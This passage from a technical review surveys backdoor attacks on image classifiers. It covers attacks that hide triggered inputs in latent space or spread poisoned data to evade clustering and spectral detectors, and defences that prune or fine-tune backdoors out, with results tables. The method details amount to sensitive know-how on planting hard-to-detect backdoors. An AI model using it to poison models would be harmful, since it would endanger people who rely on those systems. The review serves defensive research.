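CIFAR-10 needs only ten projections, and repeated estimates from 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images varied much less than they did with random lines.

Projecting a latent vector onto a class's row gives the score for that class, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The penalty therefore compares the distribution of aeroplane scores in the two groups, then that of cat scores, and so on.

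Doan and colleagues state a theorem that this penalty is a true distance, meaning that it is zero only if the two latent distributions are identical. That can't be right for ten rows in 512 dimensions. Shifting the latent representation of every triggered input by the same vector, perpendicular to all ten rows, changes no class score and leaves the penalty at zero, but it could move the whole group far from the clean one. The proof in the supplement relies on the projections being injective, and ten numbers can't determine a 512-dimensional vector. A defender might look for the backdoor in the 502 or more directions that don't affect the penalty.

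The penalty also applies only to the generator. For every dataset except the digits, Doan and colleagues freeze the generator after 50 epochs and train the classifier for another 450 on the usual clean and triggered losses. During that last 90% of training, nothing in the stated objective keeps clean and triggered inputs close in latent space. They stay close anyway, perhaps because the generator has learned to produce noise that resembles real features of the target class.

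### How well the groups merge

Doan and colleagues ran activation clustering and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index. The index measures how often the clustering correctly groups or separates pairs of images, corrected for chance. It is 1 if the two clusters exactly match the clean and triggered groups, and about 0 for a random split. Doan and colleagues also tested adversarial embedding, an earlier attack by Tan and Shokri (2020) in which a second network is trained to distinguish triggered from clean inputs by their latent vectors, while the classifier is trained to make them harder to distinguish. The table gives the index, with the attack success rate in brackets.

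| Network and dataset | BadNets | Adversarial embedding | Wasserstein backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 (96.2%) | 0.0002 (99.9%) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 (76.4%) | 0.038 (99.8%) |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 (91.4%) | 0.014 (99.7%) |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 (74.3%) | 0.101 (99.9%) |

These values are easier to interpret as accuracies. If the groups are equally large and the clustering puts a share $a$ of each in the right cluster, the index is approximately $(2a-1)^2$. An index of 0.998 then means that almost every image is in the right cluster, 0.642 means that 90% are, 0.101 means 66%, and 0.0002 means 51%.

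On CIFAR-10 with VGG, clustering does no better than chance against either latent-space attack, so the difference between 0.0006 and 0.0002 is meaningless. The Wasserstein backdoor has a real advantage in the other three rows, though clustering still beats chance on traffic signs with VGG. Some of the comparison may be unfair to adversarial embedding, because the supplement quotes success rates of 90% and 94% for the two datasets from Tan and Shokri's own paper.

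In the all-to-one setting, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on all four datasets, compared with 100% for LIRA. But its perturbation budget was 0.01, twice LIRA's, so hiding the triggered inputs in latent space may have required more noise.

Doan and colleagues mixed 5,000 clean images with 500 triggered ones and plotted their spectral-signature scores. The two groups' scores overlapped, with no clear gap. They didn't test SPECTRE, the defence that removed nearly all the triggered images from six ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' comparison.

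### Which clean inputs can a triggered input resemble?

It's natural to describe latent stealth as making a triggered image look the same to the network as its clean original. In the penultimate layer this is impossible if the attack works. Suppose the model puts a clean image $x$ in class $y$, with a score $m$ points above that of the target class $t$, and puts the triggered copy in $t$. The scores are linear in the latent vector, so subtracting one condition from the other gives

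$$(w_y - w_t)\cdot\big(h(x) - h(T(x))\big) > m$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\|h(T(x)) - h(x)\| > \frac{m}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

If the cat score is 8 higher than the aeroplane score and the weight rows for the two classes differ by a vector of length 2, the trigger has to move the cat's latent vector by more than 4. The trigger must move the vector further when the model is more confident about the clean image.

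This limit does not prevent the triggered image from lying among the clean aeroplanes inside the target class's region. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all compare images with the same label, so to evade them an attacker needs the triggered images to match the clean aeroplanes in latent space.

Earlier layers give the attacker more freedom. The activations of a triggered image still can't exactly match those of the clean original in any layer that all the information passes through, because the network would then give both the same answer. But later layers can amplify a small difference into a large one, so the activations of a triggered cat image may stay close to those of the original for much of the network.

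In the Wasserstein backdoor's formula, $F_c$ contains all the clean images and $F_b$ all the triggered ones. In an all-to-one attack these two distributions can't coincide, because the model assigns about a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images to the target class but nearly all of the triggered ones. In an all-to-all attack both sets contain the same mixture of predicted classes, so a complete match is possible. However, Doan and colleagues compare triggered images with clean images from the trigger's target class, both when they explain their projections and in their measurements.

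The supplement gives those measurements as a normalised Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered images with the same predicted class. For all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.253 for WaNet, 0.261 for LIRA and 0.084 for the Wasserstein backdoor, compared with 0.027 between two random subsets of clean images. For all-to-all attacks, the distances were 0.471, 0.463 and 0.125 respectively, with the same 0.027 baseline.

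The new attack closed most of the gap, but its triggered images remained three to five times as far from clean ones as clean images were from each other. Qi and colleagues write that attackers who control training have already made triggered inputs completely indistinguishable from clean ones, and cite this attack among others. The distances don't support that claim, although a defender who doesn't know which images are triggered can't compute the distances directly.

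### Why LIRA passes one latent test and fails another

Doan and colleagues report in LIRA's supplement that the attack passes the spectral-signature test. In a later paper, they describe the Wasserstein backdoor without its penalty as similar to LIRA and show that it produces widely separated clusters. If LIRA's triggered images also form a distinct cluster, it is unclear why a test for distinct groups doesn't find them.

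LIRA's triggered images are about as far from clean ones as WaNet's. Doan and colleagues measured the distance, 0.261, on LIRA itself and without drawing a map, so two possible objections to the later results don't apply to it. The later baseline isn't quite LIRA, because it uses the Wasserstein backdoor's settings, including the larger noise budget. Pictures of clusters can also mislead, because t-SNE, the algorithm that draws them, preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves distances.

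A more likely explanation is that the spectral test is too weak. It scores images along one direction, which points to the triggered group only if that group dominates the variance. With 500 triggered images among 5,000 clean ones, $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 0.083, so the group can lie about three times the class's largest standard deviation away without determining that direction. A plot computed from all the dimensions would show such a group clearly. Qi and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with spectral signatures missing over a third of the encoder-noise images and SPECTRE missing none.

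So the two results are compatible, and the clusters are better evidence of how well LIRA hides triggered inputs in latent space. The LIRA paper's claim that the attack bypasses existing defences holds only for the defences that Doan and colleagues chose to test.

### Other ways to hide

Zhong and colleagues' penalty is simpler than a Wasserstein distance. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, pull the latent vector of every triggered image towards the mean of the clean images in the target class, and update that mean as training continues:

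$$R = \big(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}} - h(T(x))\big)^2$$

This penalty pulls triggered inputs towards the right class, but towards a single point in it. If the clean values are 1, 2 and 4, the penalty is smallest when all three triggered values equal the mean, 2.33. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets would still be 1.25, because the clean values are spread out and the triggered ones are not. A detector that flags distant outliers would miss such a group, but one that flags unusually tight clusters near the centre of a class might find it.

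The trigger changes each pixel value by at most one grey level, and on traffic signs it changes fewer than 1% of the values. Zhong and colleagues didn't run clustering or spectral tests. Their evidence for the penalty comes from pruning. When they trained without the penalty, removing 504 neurons cut the attack's success to 23% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 3 points. When they trained with it, pruning couldn't reduce the attack's success without also reducing clean accuracy. That suggests the penalty makes triggered and clean images use more of the same neurons, which isn't quite the same as placing them together in latent space.

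Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, instead compare each triggered image with its own clean original. They first train a small auxiliary classifier $a^{(l)}$ on each chosen layer of an honest model, then freeze these classifiers. While planting the backdoor, they penalise the difference between the auxiliary outputs for the two versions of the image:

$$\sum_{l} \lambda^{(l)} \big| a^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_x) - a^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_{T(x)}) \big|$$

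where $z^{(l)}$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ and the weights $\lambda^{(l)}$ add up to 1.

In ResNet34, the chosen layers are the last three residual blocks, which extend up to the output layer, where the limit on matching applies. The attack still succeeded about 99% of the time. This may be because the auxiliary classifiers stay frozen while the rest of the model keeps learning, so its output layer can come to rely on directions that the auxiliaries don't use. The backdoor would then be undetectable by the auxiliaries but clearly visible in the whole latent vector.

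The choice of comparison might even help a defender. If triggered cats stay close to clean cats but carry the label "aeroplane", they should form an obvious second cluster among the aeroplanes. Zhao and colleagues tested STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two weight-repair methods, but no defence that inspects latent clusters.

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* describes an attack that places triggered inputs in the gap between classes in latent space. The attacker starts with a clean model and freezes everything except its output layer. They compute artificial latent vectors that are one-quarter target class and three-quarters another class, label them as the target class, and retrain the output layer on them, which expands the target's region into the gap. To trigger the backdoor, they adjust an image's pixels until its latent vector resembles an equal mixture of the two classes,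 which now falls within the expanded region.

On CIFAR-10 the adjusted Rand index was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for BadNets and 0.99 for WaNet. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.40, compared with 1.00 for both of the others. By the earlier conversion, an index of 0.48 means clustering still puts about 85% of the images in the right group. One would expect this from triggered images halfway between two classes, and the mode-mixture paper acknowledges that attacks built for latent stealth hide better.

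Its ablation test also shows how much of the attack is an ordinary adversarial example. Without mixtures, the attacker has to push an image all the way to the latent vectors of real target-class images, which also works on the original model because the frozen layers are unchanged. This took noise with an average length of 2.90 on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1.28 and 6.0 for the backdoor. The backdoor therefore cuts the noise by more than half, but the attacker could succeed without it by adding more noise.

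### Weakening the separation through data alone

All of these attacks need access to the model or its training process. Qi and colleagues suspect that latent separability has two causes, and they showed that an attacker who can only contribute training images can also weaken it by countering both.

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch add the trigger to images from all classes but give the target label to only some of them. The rest, half of the triggered images in Adap-Blend and two-thirds in Adap-Patch, keep their correct labels. A model that let the trigger outweigh the rest of the image would misclassify these correctly labelled images, so it has to combine the trigger with the image's content. This makes the latent vectors of triggered images more like those of clean ones.

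Correctly labelled triggered images also teach the model to ignore the trigger, so Qi and colleagues use a stronger trigger in the attack than in training. Adap-Blend cuts a pattern into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each triggered training image at 15% opacity, then uses the complete pattern at 20% in the attack. Adap-Patch puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each triggered training image and uses two opaque ones together in the attack. Varying the trigger also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a compact cluster in latent space.

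Adap-Blend needs both its correctly labelled images and its weaker, varied triggers. With both, SPECTRE removed 7% of the mislabelled images. It removed 67% without the correctly labelled images and 28% without the weaker, varied triggers. Without those triggers, the attack also succeeded only 52% of the time even with no defence. Poisoning fewer images wasn't enough to evade SPECTRE, which still found 84% of the poisoned images when an ordinary blending attack used only 50.

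The number of correctly labelled images affects both how well the attack hides and how often it succeeds. With 150 mislabelled images, adding 200 correctly labelled ones reduced SPECTRE's detections to zero and left a success rate of 74%. Adding 450 reduced success to 57% without making the attack any stealthier. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, the attack became much less stealthy because the model had enough examples to learn a strong trigger signal anyway.

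Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best divided clean from triggered images. The two groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks, but some separation remained.

An attacker can also choose which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) reports that random selection mostly picks images typical of their class, which end up furthest from the target class once they carry a trigger. The attack instead picks images for which a separately trained model gives the true and target classes similar probabilities.

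They support the idea with a simplified model in which the target class is a uniform disc of radius $r$. Its variance is $r^2/4$ in every direction, so a triggered image at distance $d$ from the centre has a squared distance, measured in standard deviations, of

$$\frac{d^2}{r^2/4} = \frac{4d^2}{r^2}$$

An image that starts near the boundary has a smaller $d$ and looks less like an outlier.

In practice, the gains were uneven. On CIFAR-10, putting the BadNets patch on boundary images instead of randomly chosen ones raised its success rate from 0.5% to 20.2% after spectral signatures had cleaned the data. Without a defence, the same choice lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 93.6%. For Adap-Patch, which spectral signatures hardly affect, the choice made almost no difference.

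### How the defenders have answered

Defenders can use methods that don't depend on latent clusters. He et al. tested STRIP and Neural Cleanse against Qi et al.'s attacks, with randomly chosen images. STRIP cut Adap-Blend's success from 76.5% to 0.7%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 72.4%. Neural Cleanse worked better against Adap-Patch, cutting its success from 97.5% to 2.2%, while STRIP left it at 21.3%. This fits Adap-Patch's design, since it activates its backdoor with small opaque patches, which Neural Cleanse looks for. Using both methods would probably stop both attacks, at least in this form.

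Another defence is a better latent test, such as SCAn (2021), which uses clean images to estimate how members of a class normally vary around their mean. It assumes that this variation is much the same for every class, then checks whether two groups with that variation fit a class much better than one group does. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the SCAn paper, compares SCAn with activation clustering and with MNTD, which looks for inputs on which the outputs of backdoored and clean models differ. For each attack, the team trained 200 backdoored models, which the detectors had to distinguish from 200 clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

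| Attack | Activation clustering | SCAn | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-aware trigger | 65.8% | 74.3% | 98.3% |
| Wasserstein backdoor | 59.8% | 70.3% | 86.0% |
| TSA | 55.3% | 63.3% | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein backdoor hid well from activation clustering, and SCAn recovered only part of the lost accuracy, reaching 62.8% on an ImageNet task. MNTD's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% on all four datasets, so merging the latent groups had not made the models behave like clean ones. ABS and TND, which Tang and colleagues class as detectors that inspect the weights, did much worse, with accuracies of 60% and 67% on CIFAR-10.

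This test may understate the Wasserstein backdoor, because the version Tang and colleagues trained seems to differ from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise within a budget of 0.01 has a length of at most $0.01\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$, but Tang and colleagues report an average of 2.86. Their version also redirected only one source class and succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 99% in the original paper.

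TSA, Tang and colleagues' own attack, evaded the latent detectors better than the Wasserstein backdoor, even though it uses no latent penalty. It first searches for small changes that bring an image close to the target class's boundary in a clean model. The backdoored model then learns to split its probability between the target class and the true class, with slightly more on the target. It therefore does not need to learn an overwhelming signal for the trigger. Qi and colleagues gave such a signal as one of two explanations for the separate cluster. TSA still succeeded 99.9% of the time with 500 poisoned images.

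## Why pruning and fine-tuning remove some backdoors and leave others

A defender who can find neither the trigger nor the triggered images can still try to repair the network's weights by pruning or fine-tuning, usually with a few hundred or a few thousand clean images. Whether a backdoor survives this has little to do with how visible its trigger is. WaNet, which uses a faint warp as its trigger, is among the easier backdoors to remove, while a backdoor triggered by an ordinary blended pattern can survive a hundred epochs of fine-tuning.

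### Removing neurons

*BadNets* had identified neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) based a defence on this finding. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned network on the clean images.

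Liu and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and road signs. Pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for road signs, and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Pruning and fine-tuning together left attack success at 0%, 2% and 29%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The road-sign figure is higher partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline, with the pruning ratio set as high as possible without lowering clean performance by more than 2.5%.

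Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases, instead of neurons that are inactive on clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ to make the network misclassify clean images. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones and mostly predicted the target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a small change may be enough to activate a backdoor neuron that is almost inactive on clean images.

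ANP therefore learns a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 for every neuron:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst small change. ANP then deletes the neurons with the lowest mask values. Because the mask has one value per neuron, 500 clean images are enough to fit it for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. On CIFAR-10, ANP cut the success rate of a blended trigger from 100% to 0.5%, while fine-pruning left it at 65%.

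*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNP, which first trains the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy on them is no better than chance. The backdoor survives this training because clean images hardly involve it, and the damaged model tends to put every image in the target class. RNP then freezes the damaged weights and learns one multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter to regain accuracy on clean images. Finally, it deletes from the original model the filters whose multipliers fall close to zero.

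Li and colleagues say that the second stage repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. A simpler explanation might be that those neurons now push clean images towards the target class, so weakening them restores accuracy.

### Retraining without removing anything

Plain fine-tuning continues training on clean images, assuming the network will lose a rule that the data no longer support. Other fine-tuning methods change the training data or how each training step works.

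FT-SAM, from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, solves

$$\min_w \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

where $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. Before each update, the method finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that most increases the clean loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. $T_w$ allows bigger changes to bigger weights, because Zhu and colleagues observed that neurons tied to the backdoor tend to have large weights.

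I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), changes the images instead. It treats a trigger as a perturbation that works on many inputs, looks for the worst one, and trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The "implicit hypergradient" accounts for how the worst $\delta$ changes as the weights change. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger's shape and can work with 100 clean images, but a single $\delta$ poorly describes a trigger that differs for every image.

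Feature shift tuning (FST) starts from the output layer. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, replace that layer's weights with random ones and then train the whole network to minimise

$$L + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle, \qquad \|w\|=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|$$

where $w^{\text{ori}}$ holds the original output weights and $w$ the new ones. The penalty pushes the new class directions away from the old ones. To keep classifying clean images correctly, the earlier layers have to move their latent representations to match. Nothing moves the triggered images in the same way, so they should lose their connection to the target class.

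On CIFAR-10, across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, FST reduced the attack success rate to an average of 0.5%, compared with 7.9% for ANP. The paper gives I-BAU's average as 54%, but the 19 success rates it lists for I-BAU average 21%. FST's claimed advantage of 32 points over I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs should therefore be about 16 points.

### When the backdoor shares neurons with normal function

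Pruning works only if the backdoor's neurons do little else. If they also help to recognise ordinary images, removing them lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the defender has to stop before the backdoor is gone.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a failure of pruning in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. Removing the least active neurons, up to a four-point loss of clean accuracy, left attack success unchanged in three cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others, with large uncertainties. The attack was clean-label, and the paper's explanation is that the network learned the trigger with the neurons it already used for clean images.

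The test left out fine-tuning, which *Temporal Poisoning* predicts would only restore clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' reasoning suggests it would also weaken the backdoor, because clean images activate the shared neurons and so produce gradients that change them. When they trained networks to confine clean classification and the backdoor to the same neurons, fine-tuning alone cut attack success on road signs from 90% to 42%, compared with a drop from 99% to 92% for the ordinary backdoor. For spoken digits, though, attack success after fine-tuning was slightly higher for the shared backdoor than for the ordinary one, at 52% against 44%. Sharing neurons clearly protects a backdoor from pruning, but it is unclear how much it exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning.

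The number of neurons a repair has to remove roughly indicates how widely a backdoor spreads. RNP removed 41 neurons for BadNets, 92 for WaNet and 112 for LIRA. Even 112 is only about 2% of the network's neurons, and removing them lowered the LIRA model's clean accuracy by less than half a point. LIRA's backdoor is therefore less entangled with normal function than its resistance to fine-pruning suggests. Some later attacks spread the backdoor on purpose, including one in a study by Xu, Liu and colleagues of 12 attacks and 17 defences.

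### When clean images produce little gradient

A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so more training on them changes little. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the gradient for that score is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times smaller.

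Zhu and colleagues tested for this effect in a CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the training images, at the original learning rate, and attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Weight sizes in the last convolutional layer barely changed. Gradients were small throughout that layer, and no larger for the neurons most affected by the trigger than for the rest. FT-SAM, which computes its gradients at weights where the clean loss is higher, reduced attack success to 4.9%.

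A higher learning rate can also compensate for small gradients. When Wu and Wang doubled the rate from 0.01 to 0.02, the attack success rate of a blended trigger after fine-tuning fell from 47% to 10%. Clean accuracy fell too, from 92% to 89%, because the defender had only 500 images and the larger steps disturbed the network's normal function.

Small gradients can't explain why some backdoors survive and others don't, because every successful backdoor leaves the clean loss low. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning left the blended trigger with a success rate of 82% but cut WaNet's from 98.9% to 1.3%. One possible reason is that WaNet's noise mode trains the model to respond only to one particular warp, and a small change to the weights may break such a specific rule. But the input-aware attack also trains its model to ignore similar but incorrect triggers, and it kept a success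 rate of 66%, so noise mode is at best part of the explanation.

### When clean images never use the trigger's direction

A linear model shows how a backdoor could survive any amount of fine-tuning. Suppose the model gives an input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, with loss $\ell(w\cdot x, y)$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w\, \ell(w\cdot x,y) = \ell'(w\cdot x,y)\,x$$

which is a multiple of the input. After $T$ steps on clean inputs $x_t$, with learning rate $\eta$ and $c_t$ for the value of $\ell'$ at step $t$, the weights are

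$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,x_t$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every clean input, so that $u\cdot x_t = 0$. Then $u\cdot w_T = u\cdot w_0$, so fine-tuning on these inputs does not change the component of the weights along $u$.

For example, suppose images have three pixels, and the third is always 0 in clean images. The trigger sets the third pixel to 1, and training on triggered images has given that pixel a weight of 5. However much fine-tuning on clean images changes the first two weights, the trigger still adds 5 to the score.

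Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is the only thing that reduces the 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, 2,000 steps multiply it by

$$(1-0.1\times0.0005)^{2000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

so it falls by about 10%, to 4.5. Halving it would take almost 14,000 steps, or about 1,400 epochs with 2,500 clean images in batches of 256. Momentum, a common setting that carries part of each step over into the next, speeds this up. At the usual value of 0.9 the decay is about ten times as fast, and 2,000 steps would remove about 63% of the weight. Defenders often fine-tune at a learning rate of 0.01, however, and that brings the loss back to 10%.

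In a deep network, the closest equivalent is a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image. With the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the weights into and out of such a neuron get no gradient. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why fine-tuning often fails without pruning.

Plain gradient descent on clean images changes a linear model's weights only in directions those images use. With 500 clean images of 3,072 values each, at least 2,572 directions go unused. Most of a deep network is different. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network typically takes in only 27 values at a time, a 3×3 patch in three colours, and patches from a handful of photographs already vary in all 27 directions. Fine-tuning also changes the early layers, which changes the activations that later layers receive, so clean images may begin to use new directions there. In Liu and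 colleagues' face-recognition network, fine-tuning alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, which could not have happened if clean images had left the backdoor's weights unchanged.

Min and colleagues also, in effect, tested this directly, although they did not present it as a test. They used linear probing, in which the defender retrains only the output layer. This is the linear model above, with latent representations in place of images. If a backdoor survives because triggered images lie in a direction that clean images don't use, linear probing should fail to remove it when the two groups are most distinct.

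When the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training set, images triggered with a blended pattern formed a group separate from clean images in latent space, and linear probing cut the attack success rate below 5% for all the attacks tested. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the two groups overlapped, and the success rate after linear probing was still 100% for BadNets and 99% for the blended pattern.

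Triggered images can form a separate group in latent space without being orthogonal to the clean images. The latent activations of a ResNet-18 are never negative, so two images that share any active neuron have a positive dot product, and training on one changes the score of the other. Min and colleagues also used very large learning rates, between 0.3 and 0.7. When the groups are separate, no clean image lies among the triggered ones to hold the class boundary in place, so the boundary can move past them. When the groups overlap, clean images of the target class hold the boundary in place, and an output layer that classifies them correctly will tend to put the triggered images in the same class.

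Latent stealth should therefore help a backdoor survive repairs that change only the output layer. It helped much less against FST, which changes the representations and cut Adap-Blend from 83% to 1.4%. By the same reasoning, linear probing might work well on LIRA, because its triggered images have half the weight in the training objective and form a distinct group, but Min and colleagues didn't test it.

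Low poisoning rates also make other repairs less effective. Li and colleagues report that RNP is weak against rates of 1% or less. In Min and colleagues' tests, a clean-label attack that altered 0.5% of the training set still succeeded 98% of the time after ANP and 82% after I-BAU, but only 1.7% after FST.

### LIRA and WaNet under repair

In LIRA's supplement, Doan and colleagues tested fine-pruning on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They gradually removed filters and plotted clean accuracy and attack success. Attack success never fell well before clean accuracy did, and they conclude that the backdoor cannot be removed without destroying the classifier.

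This conclusion is too strong, because the plots cover only pruning. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning because pruning can fail when the clean task and the backdoor share neurons. Also, half of the plots are for the all-to-all attack, which works only if the model recognises the true class. Its success must therefore fall along with clean accuracy, regardless of which neurons carry the backdoor.

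Li and colleagues later tested LIRA against stronger repairs on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-pruning | I-BAU | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Input-aware trigger | 100% | 41.7% | 18.7% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 68.9% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
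| LIRA | 100% | 87.8% | 51.3% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 71.9% | 85.2% | 33.4% | 23.7% | 1.1% |

LIRA resists fine-pruning, which also lowered its model's clean accuracy by almost ten points. It survived I-BAU better than any of the other 11 attacks in the test, perhaps because I-BAU looks for one perturbation that works on many images, while LIRA computes new noise for each. But RNP removed most of the backdoor, cutting the attack's success rate to 13.5% while lowering clean accuracy only from 92.7% to 92.3%. That success rate is still far too high for a safety-critical system. Adap-Blend's success rate rose after fine-pruning, probably because pruning damaged the features that had competed with the trigger.

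Many of these papers use BackdoorBench, a shared code library and benchmark. Its *attack.LIRA* documents a version of LIRA with both training stages, but the papers on FT-SAM and FST don't include LIRA. The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under BackdoorBench's usual conditions, with 5% of the training images available for repair. The smooth trigger is the low-frequency pattern of Zeng and colleagues.

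| Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Blended pattern | 97.7% | 82.2% | 8.3% | 57.4% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Smooth trigger | 99.1% | 93.9% | 21.3% | 26.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Encoder noise | 97.1% | 90.0% | 20.3% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Input-aware trigger | 98.4% | 65.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
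| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Fine-pruning left WaNet with a 69% attack success rate in Li and colleagues' test but only 0.7% in Zhu and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues' defender had five times as many clean images, and their repaired model kept 93% clean accuracy, compared with 86% in Li and colleagues' test. The lower accuracy suggests that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning after pruning was weak or missing. The results for ANP against the blended pattern differ in the other direction, with an attack success rate of 0.5% in Li and colleagues' test and 57% in Zhu and colleagues'.

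*TARE* (2026) gives more evidence that the experimental set-up can determine whether a repair works. BackdoorBench's own fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on backdoors planted with BackdoorBench, but 36.9% on those that *TARE* planted separately. Another repair, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher, at first removed none of 14 backdoors because the learning rate was too low to remove the backdoor from the teacher. With a better teacher, it removed 13 of the 14.

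*TARE* also applied that repair to a model that had never been poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by 1.64 points, more than the 1.49-point drop on backdoored models. So the accuracy drop that papers report after removing a backdoor may come mostly from retraining on too few images.

### Masks that work in both directions

ANP and RNP check that the network still works without the neurons they remove. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also check what the removed parts do by themselves. Their method learns two numbers for each channel, a mask value $a$ and a selection value $s$, and combines them into a mask and its inverse:

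$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big)$$

$$\bar a' = \sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

$\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and a large $k$ makes the rise steep. If $s$ is 0, either the mask or its inverse keeps the channel, but not both. If $s$ is 1, both keep it. The method can therefore leave shared channels alone and only has to sort the rest into those needed for normal classification and those needed for the backdoor.

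Training starts by finding a channel mask that preserves the model's answers on clean images and whose inverse ruins them. The method then alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a change to each clean image that makes the full model and the inverse-masked model give the same wrong answer. The inverse mask removes most channels specific to normal classification, so the change has to work mainly through the backdoor or the shared channels. In the second, it adjusts the mask so that the pruned model gives the original answer despite the change.

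Because the method computes a separate change for each image, it could in principle imitate WaNet or LIRA better than I-BAU can. The changes can also be as large as the full range of pixel values, so the method relies mainly on the inverse mask to keep the search away from ordinary adversarial examples.

Dunnett and colleagues report that the method beats earlier pruning methods, works with little data and is competitive with the best fine-tuning. They also found it better than fine-tuning at restoring the correct class of triggered images. Attack success rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only how often triggered images get the attacker's chosen label. If that label is "speed limit", a repaired model that classifies a triggered stop sign as a warning sign still counts as a success for the defender.

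### Re-activating a backdoor after repair

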